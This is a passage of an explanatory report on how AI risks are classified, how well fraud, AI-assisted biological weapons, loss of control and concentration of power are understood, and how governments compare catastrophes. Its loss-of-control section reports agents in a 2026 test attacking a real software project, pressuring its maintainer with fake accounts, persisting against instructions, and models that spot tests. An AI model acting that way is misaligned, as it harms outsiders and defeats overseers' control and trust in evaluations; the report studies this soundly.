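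Chin's dimensions don't include time frame, but Chin's list of risks reflects it by treating sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Chin also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers a risk's speed and how hard it would be to reverse. Those are parts of time frame and severity, so nothing about AI prevents a risk taxonomy from including them.

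Speed is central to Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks. Existential risks are usually separated from social ones, such as discrimination and misinformation, by how far the harm extends and whether people can recover from it. On the accumulative view, that separation is misleading because social harms can contribute to a collapse.

If so, rating risks one at a time will understate any risk that does much of its damage by weakening something else. A wave of political deepfakes might deserve a low severity score by itself, but if it also leaves voters unable to agree on who won an election, it contributes to harms that would score much higher. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds and the probabilities for other work, so the argument gives good reason to suspect that such scores are too low but doesn't show how much to raise them.

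Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) sort risks by mechanism in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*. They cover catastrophes of every kind, including natural ones, and ask three questions about each scenario.

1. Which critical system does it damage? A critical system is one whose serious disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive. The possibilities include the human body, ecosystems, and the technology and institutions that supply people with food and power.
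2. How does the damage spread around the world? Dust can spread through the atmosphere, a financial panic through human networks, and a virus by copying itself.
3. Why did people fail to prevent or limit it? The failure might lie with individuals, with groups, with institutions, or with the lack of any institution that could act.

A pandemic could begin with a bat, a laboratory accident, or a terrorist who had help from a language model. A taxonomy of causes excludes the first from AI risk and separates the other two by intent. In the mechanism scheme, all three damage human bodies and spread by replication, and they differ mainly in which safeguards failed. Vaccine factories and better ventilation would therefore help against all three, even if nobody knows which is most likely.

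The scheme is less useful for slow or contained harms. It applies only to global catastrophes, so it excludes ordinary fraud. It also has no scale for comparing the catastrophes it covers.

### The seven schemes on the five dimensions

"No" in the table means that the scheme does not sort or grade risks on that dimension, though its authors may still discuss it.

| Scheme | Type | Severity | Likelihood | Time frame | Comprehension |
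| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Three causal questions; 7 domains and 24 subdomains | No | No | No, only before or after deployment | No |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | No | No | No | No, but the text reviews the evidence |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | Three levels | No, but an appendix discusses quantifying existential risk | No | No |
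| Chin | Seven dimensions | No; covers only catastrophic risks | No | Partly: separates sudden from gradual loss of control | No |
| Kasirzadeh | Two causal paths | No; covers only existential risks | No, left for other work | Yes, sudden or gradual | No |
| CNAS | Four areas of AI safety | Four levels, by a state's ability to respond | No, only remarks in prose | No, only remarks in prose | No, only remarks in prose |
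| Avin and colleagues | System damaged, way of spreading, failure of prevention | No; covers only global catastrophes | No | No | No, though gaps in the scheme can point to missing research |

The think tank CNAS comes closest to covering all five dimensions, but only through comparisons. It describes catastrophic AI risks as less speculative than existential ones, which is a judgement about comprehension, and the capabilities behind them as nearer, which is a judgement about time frame. It also argues that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to start in China, because of the government's push for rapid development, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of accidents. These claims are about groups of risks, so they would not help anyone rank a cyberattack against an engineered pandemic.

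A taxonomy can reasonably leave out likelihood, because probabilities change with every new model and safeguard, while a class such as fraud can stay useful for decades. A separate group can also add ratings later, as Saeri and colleagues did. Leaving out comprehension is harder to defend, because without it a reader can't tell whether an entry rests on thousands of police reports or a single thought experiment. The MIT database links each entry to its source, so a patient reader can check, but it doesn't rate how well each risk is understood.

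### How the choice of classes changes a ranking

The invented figures below describe one broad class, its three parts and two other risks. Severity scores run from 1 to 5, and the broad class's score is the average of its parts' scores.

| Risk | Expected loss per year | Severity score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons and cyberattacks, as one class | £1,200 million | 3.3 |
| Cyberattacks alone | £700 million | 3 |
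| Biological weapons alone | £400 million | 5 |
| Armed drones alone | £100 million | 2 |
| Fraud | £900 million | 1 |
| Concentration of power | £600 million | 4 |

Suppose an agency ranks these risks by expected loss. If it treats weapons and cyberattacks as one class, that class comes first, ahead of fraud and concentration of power. If it splits the class into cyberattacks, biological weapons and drones, the order becomes fraud, cyberattacks, concentration of power, biological weapons and drones, even though the risks themselves have not changed.

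Splitting the broad class has the opposite effect on biological weapons when risks are ranked by average severity. Biological weapons rank first on their own, but second, behind concentration of power, as part of the broad class, because the milder attacks in that class lower its average. Averaging scores on an ordinal scale has other problems, but class boundaries would still affect the ranking without them. Splitting a class tends to push it down a list based on totals and can push its worst part up a list based on averages. Merging three classes into one does the reverse.

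If people vote for their biggest worries, the ranking depends on how many votes each person has. With one vote each, people worried about weapons may split between the three new weapons classes, and each class could rank below fraud. With three votes each, they can back all three, and those classes might take the top three places.

A taxonomy can also determine whether something appears in a ranking at all. Slattery and colleagues give competitive dynamics a subdomain, so experts can rate it against fraud or privacy. Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics as a risk amplifier, which makes every other risk more likely and more severe. On their approach, it makes little sense to ask whether racing is worse than biological weapons, because racing is one of the factors that increase the risk from those weapons.

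Ranking specific scenarios instead of classes removes some ambiguity, but anyone can divide a scenario into ever smaller ones until each has a negligible probability. A better approach is to group risks according to the decision being made. If a single safeguard, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would reduce several biological risks, it makes sense to add up those risks when deciding whether to pay for it. But each grouping suits only one decision, so this approach can't provide the correct classes for an all-purpose list.

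### Dangerous capabilities and weapons in the MIT taxonomy

The boundary between two subdomains of the MIT domain taxonomy is blurred. An early version had one class for AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes. Slattery and colleagues decided that this class mixed how systems behave with what they are able to do, such as persuading people or developing weapons, so they moved the abilities into a new subdomain called "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The new subdomain overlaps with an existing one for people who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

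Saeri and colleagues place a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system helping someone synthesise a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

Coders put each database entry in the most relevant subdomain to avoid counting it twice. The experts in the survey had no such rule. They rated each subdomain from its description, and both descriptions mention developing weapons, so the same imagined attack could raise both ratings.

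The experts rated the two subdomains almost identically. Both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm within five years, if nobody adds new safeguards, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. These similar ratings don't prove that the experts had the same events in mind, since two different dangers can be equally bad.

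The probability of a merged class depends on how much the two classes overlap. If the experts were imagining the same catastrophes both times, it is about 21.5%. If the two kinds of catastrophe are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (0.785 × 0.79), or about 38%. If at most one of them can happen, it is 42.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, so we can't tell from their data which figure is closest.

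## How well four AI risks are understood: incidents, experiments and theory

The main taxonomies don't rate how well each AI risk is understood, so readers have to judge that from the evidence. The evidence on fraud includes victims and police reports. There is a laboratory trial on biological weapons, some test incidents and a lot of theory on loss of control, and little besides theory and history on concentration of power.

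Three questions make it possible to grade such different evidence in the same way.

- Mechanism: can people trace the steps from cause to harm, and has anyone seen those steps happen?
- Likelihood: are there enough similar cases, or a well-tested model, to estimate how probable the harm is?
- Consequences: can anyone defend an upper limit on how bad the harm would be?

A risk can do well on one question and badly on another. Nuclear war, for instance, does much better on mechanism than on likelihood.

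### Fraud and the records of AI incidents

AI-enabled fraud is the best understood of the four risks. A criminal imitates somebody the victim trusts, and the victim hands over money. Investigators have seen every step many times.

The consequences also have a rough upper limit. Victims reported more than $16 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024. That total includes fake investments, ransomware and other crimes, whether or not they involved AI, so the reported losses from AI-enabled fraud must be smaller.

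The share of the fraud that involves AI is harder to measure. Suppose that in a hypothetical year 1,000 people lose money to cloned voices, 200 of them go to the police, and 50 of those realise the voice was fake. The police would record 50 cases of voice cloning, a twentieth of the true number. If newspapers then ran stories about voice cloning, and 100 of the 200 people who went to the police the next year realised the voice was fake, recorded cases would double without any change in the crime. Some victims would have fallen for an ordinary phone call anyway, so even a perfect count of AI-enabled fraud would overstate the harm that AI added.

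Incident databases have a different weakness because they depend on news coverage. In the best known, the AI Incident Database, contributors submit press reports of harm involving AI, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. By January 2025 it held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*). One entry describes deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

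A database like this is good evidence that a kind of harm has happened and of how it happened, but poor evidence of how often it happens. The AI Incident Database's entry for a July 2026 test, discussed below, lists several press articles, although investigators found no real-world harm from the test. By contrast, a thousand pensioners who each lose £500 may get no press coverage.

Rao and colleagues used the database to check whether researchers and developers worry about the AI harms that reach the news. They compared it with the MIT repository, which then held 967 risks described by researchers, and with the warnings developers write when they share models on the website Hugging Face. The table gives the share of each source that falls into five of the MIT taxonomy's seven domains.

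| Domain | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook harms that work by deceiving people. That is fair for developers, though their percentages are unreliable because most of the warnings are copies of one another and the comparison counts every copy. The conclusion is weaker for researchers, because their 17% for malicious use is not far below the 22% in the database, and there is no reason a list of possible harms should match the mix of harms reported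 in newspapers.

Rao and colleagues defend the researchers' interest in social and economic harms. Such harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace to their causes and make the news less often. About 4% of the researchers' risks concern the centralization of power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An incident database would probably miss most of this even if it were happening, because there may be no particular day when a reporter could say it happened. A low incident count is therefore decent evidence against a fast, visible harm but very weak evidence against a slow one.

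### Biological weapons and the trial with 153 novices

Scientists know a good deal about how pathogens spread and kill, but much less about whether an AI model can help an untrained person do laboratory work. Models do very well on written biology tests, but these tests can't measure whether a beginner could keep cells alive with a model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to make a virus that gene therapists use. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants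 to have both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal.

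It is easy to read too much into this result because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69% succeeded against 55%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group reached the step than the other group. In a pooled analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

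The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. Before the results were known, a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish. Someone set on mass murder, however, might have money, some training and years to practise, which would make success more likely than it was in the trial. But an attacker would also have to find the materials, equip a laboratory and join the separate steps into one project, which the trial's participants did not have to do.

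The trial also cannot establish how much risk the models of late 2026 pose. Its participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, which often made errors in the genetic analysis required for one of the tasks. Newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors, and people have had more practice getting useful answers from models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

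Even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps people carry out biological attacks would not show how many people want to, and there have been too few attacks to estimate that number. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, and nobody knows how much worse a deliberately designed one could be.

### Loss of control and the July 2026 test

Until recently, the evidence for loss of control consisted mostly of arguments. There are now real cases in which AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) ignored the limits of a task and acted against people.

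In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well agents from several companies could solve a hacking challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert.

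One explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, as its written reasoning often stated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

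With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they had described an attack as harmful when asked.

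A mistake about the maintainer doesn't explain this well, because a model that was only mistaken should have stopped as the evidence accumulated. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect something like motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue, but they could not establish the cause. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* points out that doing so would take more experiments and details of how Anthropic trained the model, and that all of the tests concerned hacking.

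The study is strong evidence that capable models can break limits they can correctly describe while pursuing a task, which is one early step in the mechanism. The later steps remain theoretical, and AISI switched the agents off without trouble in July.

The incident is little help in estimating likelihood. Two of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single run of an OpenAI model, and the rest came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. But these runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions for others, and later agents found and used them. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which made it seem impossible to solve within the rules.

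Another set of records gives a very different impression. After four incidents in its testing, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe, fewer than one per two million transcripts. The two figures measure different things under different conditions. Neither is the probability that people will lose control of AI within ten years, and no agreed method converts one into the other.

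Good behaviour in a test is also becoming harder to interpret, because a model that has become better at spotting tests can produce the same results as one that has become safer. In an earlier study, AISI found no sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In the recreated July incident, the newer Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it showed more awareness that its alignment might be under test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

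METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, met a similar problem in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with the rating as its best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It put less weight on their training or on Anthropic's safeguards. It thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and it was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

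By METR's reasoning, the low rating is temporary because it depends on what AI systems can't currently do. It has to be reassessed regularly as they become more capable. The worst outcome under the theory is human extinction, and no evidence supports assuming a less severe worst case.

### Concentration of power

The theory of how AI could concentrate power starts from the fact that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to obey. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed whoever controlled them, a future coup might not face such refusals.

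The slower route also has precedents. The English East India Company began as a trading business in 1600 and came to govern much of India with its own army, until the British government took over in 1858.

These examples show that both routes are possible without AI, but not how much AI would change the odds. That depends on two disputed questions: whether AI will replace the particular people whose refusal matters rather than just make them more productive, and whether the most capable systems will stay in a few hands or spread quickly enough for rivals to check each other's power.

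Nobody can run a trial of a permanent dictatorship, but several observations would bear on the steps towards one.

- Researchers could count how many people are in a position to refuse an unlawful order in an army unit or a tax office, before and after it adopts AI. If the number barely changes as automation spreads, the theory looks weaker.
- They could test in simulation whether models help with illegal seizures of power, much as AISI tested them on hacking.
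- They could track how far the best private systems are ahead of those available to everyone else.
- They could record whether AI companies and governments still obey courts when a ruling is very costly to them.

Some evidence already exists on the third point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. This supports one premise of the theory, but it doesn't show that a company could turn such a lead into power that nobody can check.

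The possible consequences range from high prices to permanent tyranny. There is no record of similar cases from which to judge where in that range the outcome would fall.

### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Three of the four risks could lead to an unprecedented catastrophe, and researchers have tried many ways to estimate the likelihood of such events. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard that might destroy civilization or humanity. They graded each method from "very low" to "high" on its rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

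Purely philosophical arguments scored worst. The best known is the doomsday argument, which treats a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. A random draw is unlikely to come from the first few per cent, so on this reasoning humanity probably doesn't have an enormously long future. The argument is easy to use, but it scored "very low" on the other three criteria. People have used it to reach conflicting estimates of the chance of extinction, 20% within a century and below 2.5% within 5,100 years.

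Other methods use data. For asteroids and large volcanic eruptions, researchers can count past events and calculate an average rate. For biological attacks, some researchers assume that large attacks follow the same statistical pattern as small ones, and extrapolate to death tolls that nobody has seen. The resulting estimates depend on that assumption, and a new technology that changes what an attacker can do is a good reason to doubt it.

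Researchers can also break a catastrophe into a chain of steps and multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. Suppose that loss of control requires four steps, and that the evidence is consistent with any probability from 10% to 50% for each. The overall probability could then be anywhere from 0.01% (0.1⁴) to 6.25% (0.5⁴), a 625-fold range, even though each step is uncertain by only a factor of five. Good evidence on one step, such as that from the AISI study, narrows this range only a little if the other steps remain as uncertain.

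Beard and colleagues find no single best method but recommend wider use of structured expert surveys such as Delphi studies, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views. They also complain that researchers in the field often keep citing poor estimates when more rigorous ones exist.

### How comprehension can fall

Understanding of AI risks can get worse even as studies accumulate, because AI systems change while researchers are studying them.

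The biology trial ended in August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. According to METR's November estimate, the capabilities of Anthropic's models are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, models advance as much during a six-month publication delay as they used to in a year. The trial is still just as informative about the models of mid-2025, but fewer and fewer decisions concern those models.

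Tests can also become less informative as models improve. A blog post for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic kept its rating for the risks of automated AI research at "low" but with less conviction, because its best tests had saturated. Models already scored so well on these tests that they couldn't register further improvement.

The same report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic found a gap in a safety filter that it had overlooked for eleven months. The discovery made Anthropic less confident in its old rating but improved its understanding of the risk, because the company had been wrong without knowing it.

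A grade for comprehension therefore needs a date. The grades below are for December 2026.

| Risk | Main evidence | Mechanism | Likelihood | Consequences | Overall comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-enabled fraud | Crime reports, incident databases | Well known | Certain to continue; AI's share unclear | Rough ceiling from total fraud losses | Good |
| AI help with biological weapons | One large trial, on mid-2025 models | Partly known; help to novices looked modest in 2025 | No reliable estimate | No firm ceiling | Partial, and falling as models improve |
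| Loss of control | Test incidents, simulations, theory | Early steps observed, later steps theoretical | No reliable estimate; low for mid-2026 models on METR's best guess | No ceiling short of extinction | Poor, though better than before 2026 |
| Concentration of power | Theory, historical analogy | Plausible; AI's contribution untested | No reliable estimate | No firm ceiling; could be permanent | Poor |

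## How governments compare unlike catastrophes

Governments have to plan for some dangers before they have good evidence about them. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of the catastrophes that could threaten human civilization over the next 30 years. The resulting RAND report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

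They searched for studies published between January 2013 and September 2023 and asked the same questions about each danger: how it could happen, what harm it would do, how likely it is, how it might change over the next decade, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They divided harm into four kinds.

- Mortality is the rough number of deaths within a few years, from "millions or fewer" up to "billions or more".
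- Ecosystem instability is damage to the natural systems that people depend on.
- Societal instability is the disruption of economies and governments.
- Reduced human capability is the loss of things like bodily health, ties to other people and control over one's surroundings.

The last three also have scales for intensity, geographic extent and duration. Willis and colleagues wanted more than a death count because a disaster could kill few people and still bring civil society to a halt. Their scheme is therefore better suited than most to assessing concentration of power, since a permanent dictatorship might need to kill very few people. Willis and colleagues do not add the four kinds of harm together.

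### Six dangers with very different evidence

The table condenses their findings on likelihood and evidence.

| Danger | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid or comet | About 30 m wide, enough to devastate a city: every 100 years. About 3 km wide, enough for global devastation: every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | 6.7 in 100,000 per year, or about once in 15,000 years | Clear that supereruptions happen; limited on when, where and their global effects |
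| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Robust on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades and tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemic | No figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

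The supereruption figure works out at about 0.2% over 30 years. An 80% chance of nuclear war, spread evenly over a century, comes to about 1.6% a year, roughly 240 times the annual chance of a supereruption. But if the chance of nuclear war is negligible, a supereruption could be more likely. The published estimates therefore don't settle even this comparison, and the AI row has no figure to compare.

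The chapter on AI cites a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. Willis and colleagues treat these figures as a record of what researchers believe and leave them out of the main table.

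### Whether leaving out a number avoids a judgement

Willis and colleagues don't compare the dangers mainly by probability, partly because the evidence is often too thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind rapid, extreme climate change. Willis and colleagues doubt that even structured surveys of experts would help much with the newest risks, whereas Beard and colleagues want researchers to use such surveys more.

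Their other reason is that the dangers come from very different processes, so comparing them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Physics determines an asteroid's path, while the chance of nuclear war depends on leaders who can change their minds overnight.

Thin evidence is a good reason to have low confidence in an estimate, but not to omit it. Willis and colleagues warn readers not to confuse low confidence with low probability, and they gave an enormous range for nuclear war, so they could have given a range for AI too. The point about different processes is persuasive against a list that contains only probabilities, but much less so against a table that describes the evidence next to each probability, as they do for asteroids.

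Instead of probabilities, they offer an account of how each catastrophe could unfold. For an engineered pandemic, such an account might treat the design of the pathogen, the laboratory work and the release as separate steps. Planners can then see which steps scientists understand and where a government could intervene, which they could not learn from a probability such as 5%.

A government that gives no probability for a catastrophe often acts on one anyway. Suppose a $100 million safety programme would remove 1% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the programme, the expected saving is p × 1% × $10 trillion, or p × $100 billion, so the programme pays for itself if p is above 0.1%. An official who goes by expected loss and rejects the programme is treating p as lower than that, even if nobody has written a figure down.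 The official has to judge whether p is above 0.1%, but doesn't have to choose between 2% and 20%, because both favour the programme.

Willis and colleagues give their own judgement about AI in words rather than numbers. They say that there is no compelling evidence that an AI takeover could occur in the next 30 years, which a reader could easily take to mean that it is very unlikely. They cite an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether the abilities of language models really emerge suddenly, neither of which is mainly about takeover. They also list the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade in one table, but write next to it that the uncertainty makes any change hard to determine. A numerical range for each period would have made their view clearer.

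### From evidence to strategy

The assessment's main chart shows 13 cases, such as small asteroids and global nuclear war. The horizontal axis runs from regional to global consequences, and the vertical axis from good evidence at the bottom to weak evidence at the top. Willis and colleagues placed the cases by rough judgement and use the chart to recommend different kinds of preparation.

| Evidence | Regional consequences | Global consequences |
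| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Test plans against many scenarios and adjust them as evidence arrives | The same, with shared monitoring and international agreements; for example, misaligned artificial general intelligence or crossing major climate thresholds |
| Good | Use and test existing national plans, such as evacuation and civil defence; for example, small asteroids or stronger hurricanes | Plan with other countries; for example, natural pandemics or large asteroids |

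(Artificial general intelligence means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks.)

For the poorly understood dangers, Willis and colleagues also call for more research and for plans that work acceptably in many possible futures instead of perfectly in one. They favour measures that help against several dangers at once. Civil defence could protect people from a limited nuclear attack or a regional volcanic eruption, whereas a spacecraft that deflects asteroids would help against only one danger.

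This is sensible advice on how to prepare, but a government can't use the chart to decide which preparations to fund first, because neither axis measures severity or likelihood. Geographic extent is a poor substitute for severity. A software fault that grounded aircraft worldwide for an afternoon would be further right on the chart than an earthquake that killed a million people in one country.

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics. Yet they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because its pathways to catastrophe are so uncertain. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, people would still need vaccines and hospital beds. The event would also belong in both the AI and pandemic rows, an overlap like the one in the MIT taxonomy.

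The evidence on AI has improved since the literature search ended in September 2023. Willis and colleagues described catastrophes caused by an extremely capable AI as thought exercises with no empirical basis. There is now empirical evidence for the early steps, which AISI observed in July 2026, and the trial with 153 novices has added evidence on biological weapons. Willis and colleagues also cited researchers who expected progress to slow, but METR has since found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

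These findings would move AI some way down the chart, towards better evidence. They mostly concern how harm could happen and how soon, so "deeply uncertain" is still a fair description of the likelihood of a catastrophe. But the claim about the next 30 years needs a new review before anyone relies on it.

### Britain's single grid

The UK government plots different kinds of risk on one grid. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment, covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring.

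1. Officials describe a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after they have excluded highly unlikely extremes.
2. They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The score reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment.
3. They score its likelihood from 1 to 5. The bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.
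4. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the results.

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen ("disease X") scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood. This system lets a hospital manager or a local council compare dozens of dangers on the same scales in a minute or two. Each department also has to commit to a likelihood band, which other people can then dispute. Willis and colleagues did not commit to likelihood bands for AI.

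The format misleads some readers about severity. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, describes a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the "most severe" risks facing the country. These risks have the highest combination of impact and likelihood. A national power outage is less likely but just as severe on the government's scale, since it also scores 5 for impact.

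Even the likelihood scores are not fully comparable. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious attacks over two, because malicious threats change faster. A chemical accident and a chemical attack that each had a 1.5% chance in any given year would therefore get different scores. The accident would have about a 7% chance over five years and score 4, while the attack would have about a 3% chance over two years and score 3. The shorter period may well suit attacks, but the two scores shouldn't be plotted on the same axis without converting them to a common period.

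The scales are also coarse at the extremes. A supereruption and a 3-kilometre asteroid would both score 1 for likelihood, although the eruption is about 670 times as likely by RAND's figures. Human extinction would score 5 for impact, the same as the loss of drinking water. The guide's grid puts each risk in one box and does not show how strong the evidence is.

In 2021 a House of Lords committee urged the British government to look further ahead and publish more of its risk assessment. In 2024 the chair of the public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans centred on influenza. Using a single worst case for each risk makes that mistake easier to make. Including disease X partly remedies this, since planners can no longer assume that they know the pathogen.

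### Where AI goes in the British system

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, rather than giving it its own place on the grid. *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks separately. Officials must still consider how chronic risks make sudden ones worse. Defence Online (2026) lists faster and more sophisticated cyberattacks as one effect of AI that the new register reflects.

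As a result, the four example risks are scattered across these documents. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has one chapter on fraud and illicit finance, one on AI, and one on the dominance of global technology companies, which is the closest match for concentration of power. Biological attacks are on the grid, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The documents therefore can't be used to rank the four by severity.

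Older guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), told officials to fit chronic risks into the common format by describing each one as an increase or decrease over a set period. This makes a slow harm look like an event, but the score then measures the change in the harm rather than its size. If fraud cost the public £10 billion every year, the assessment would show no increase. In 2023 the Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the register to make it more usable, and said these risks needed a separate process.

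Separating chronic from acute risks is reasonable in most cases, but AI could cause harm in both ways. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe would be chronic, and a decisive one would be acute. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked in February whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk and kept all risks in the register under review. In July the government added seven risks, including interference in democracy and a cyberattack on water infrastructure, but not loss of control.

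Leaving loss of control out of the grid is defensible, because the register is for emergency planners, who need a plausible scenario within the next few years, and the later steps in a loss of control are still theoretical. Officials do include Disease X without knowing exactly what would cause it, but they can judge its likelihood from past pandemics. They have no such record for loss of control. But a reader who sees only the grid may think the government considers loss of control less serious than a heatwave, when officials haven't compared the two.

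### Whether terrorism and floods can share one measure

Homeland Security had considered a more ambitious comparison years before the RAND assessment. At Congress's request, a committee of the US National Academies independently reviewed six of the department's models and processes. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) distinguishes between integrated analysis, which puts all risks on a common measure, and comparative analysis, which sets them side by side without one. The committee recommended comparative analysis, concluding that no single meaningful indicator could combine terrorism and natural disasters with the methods then available.

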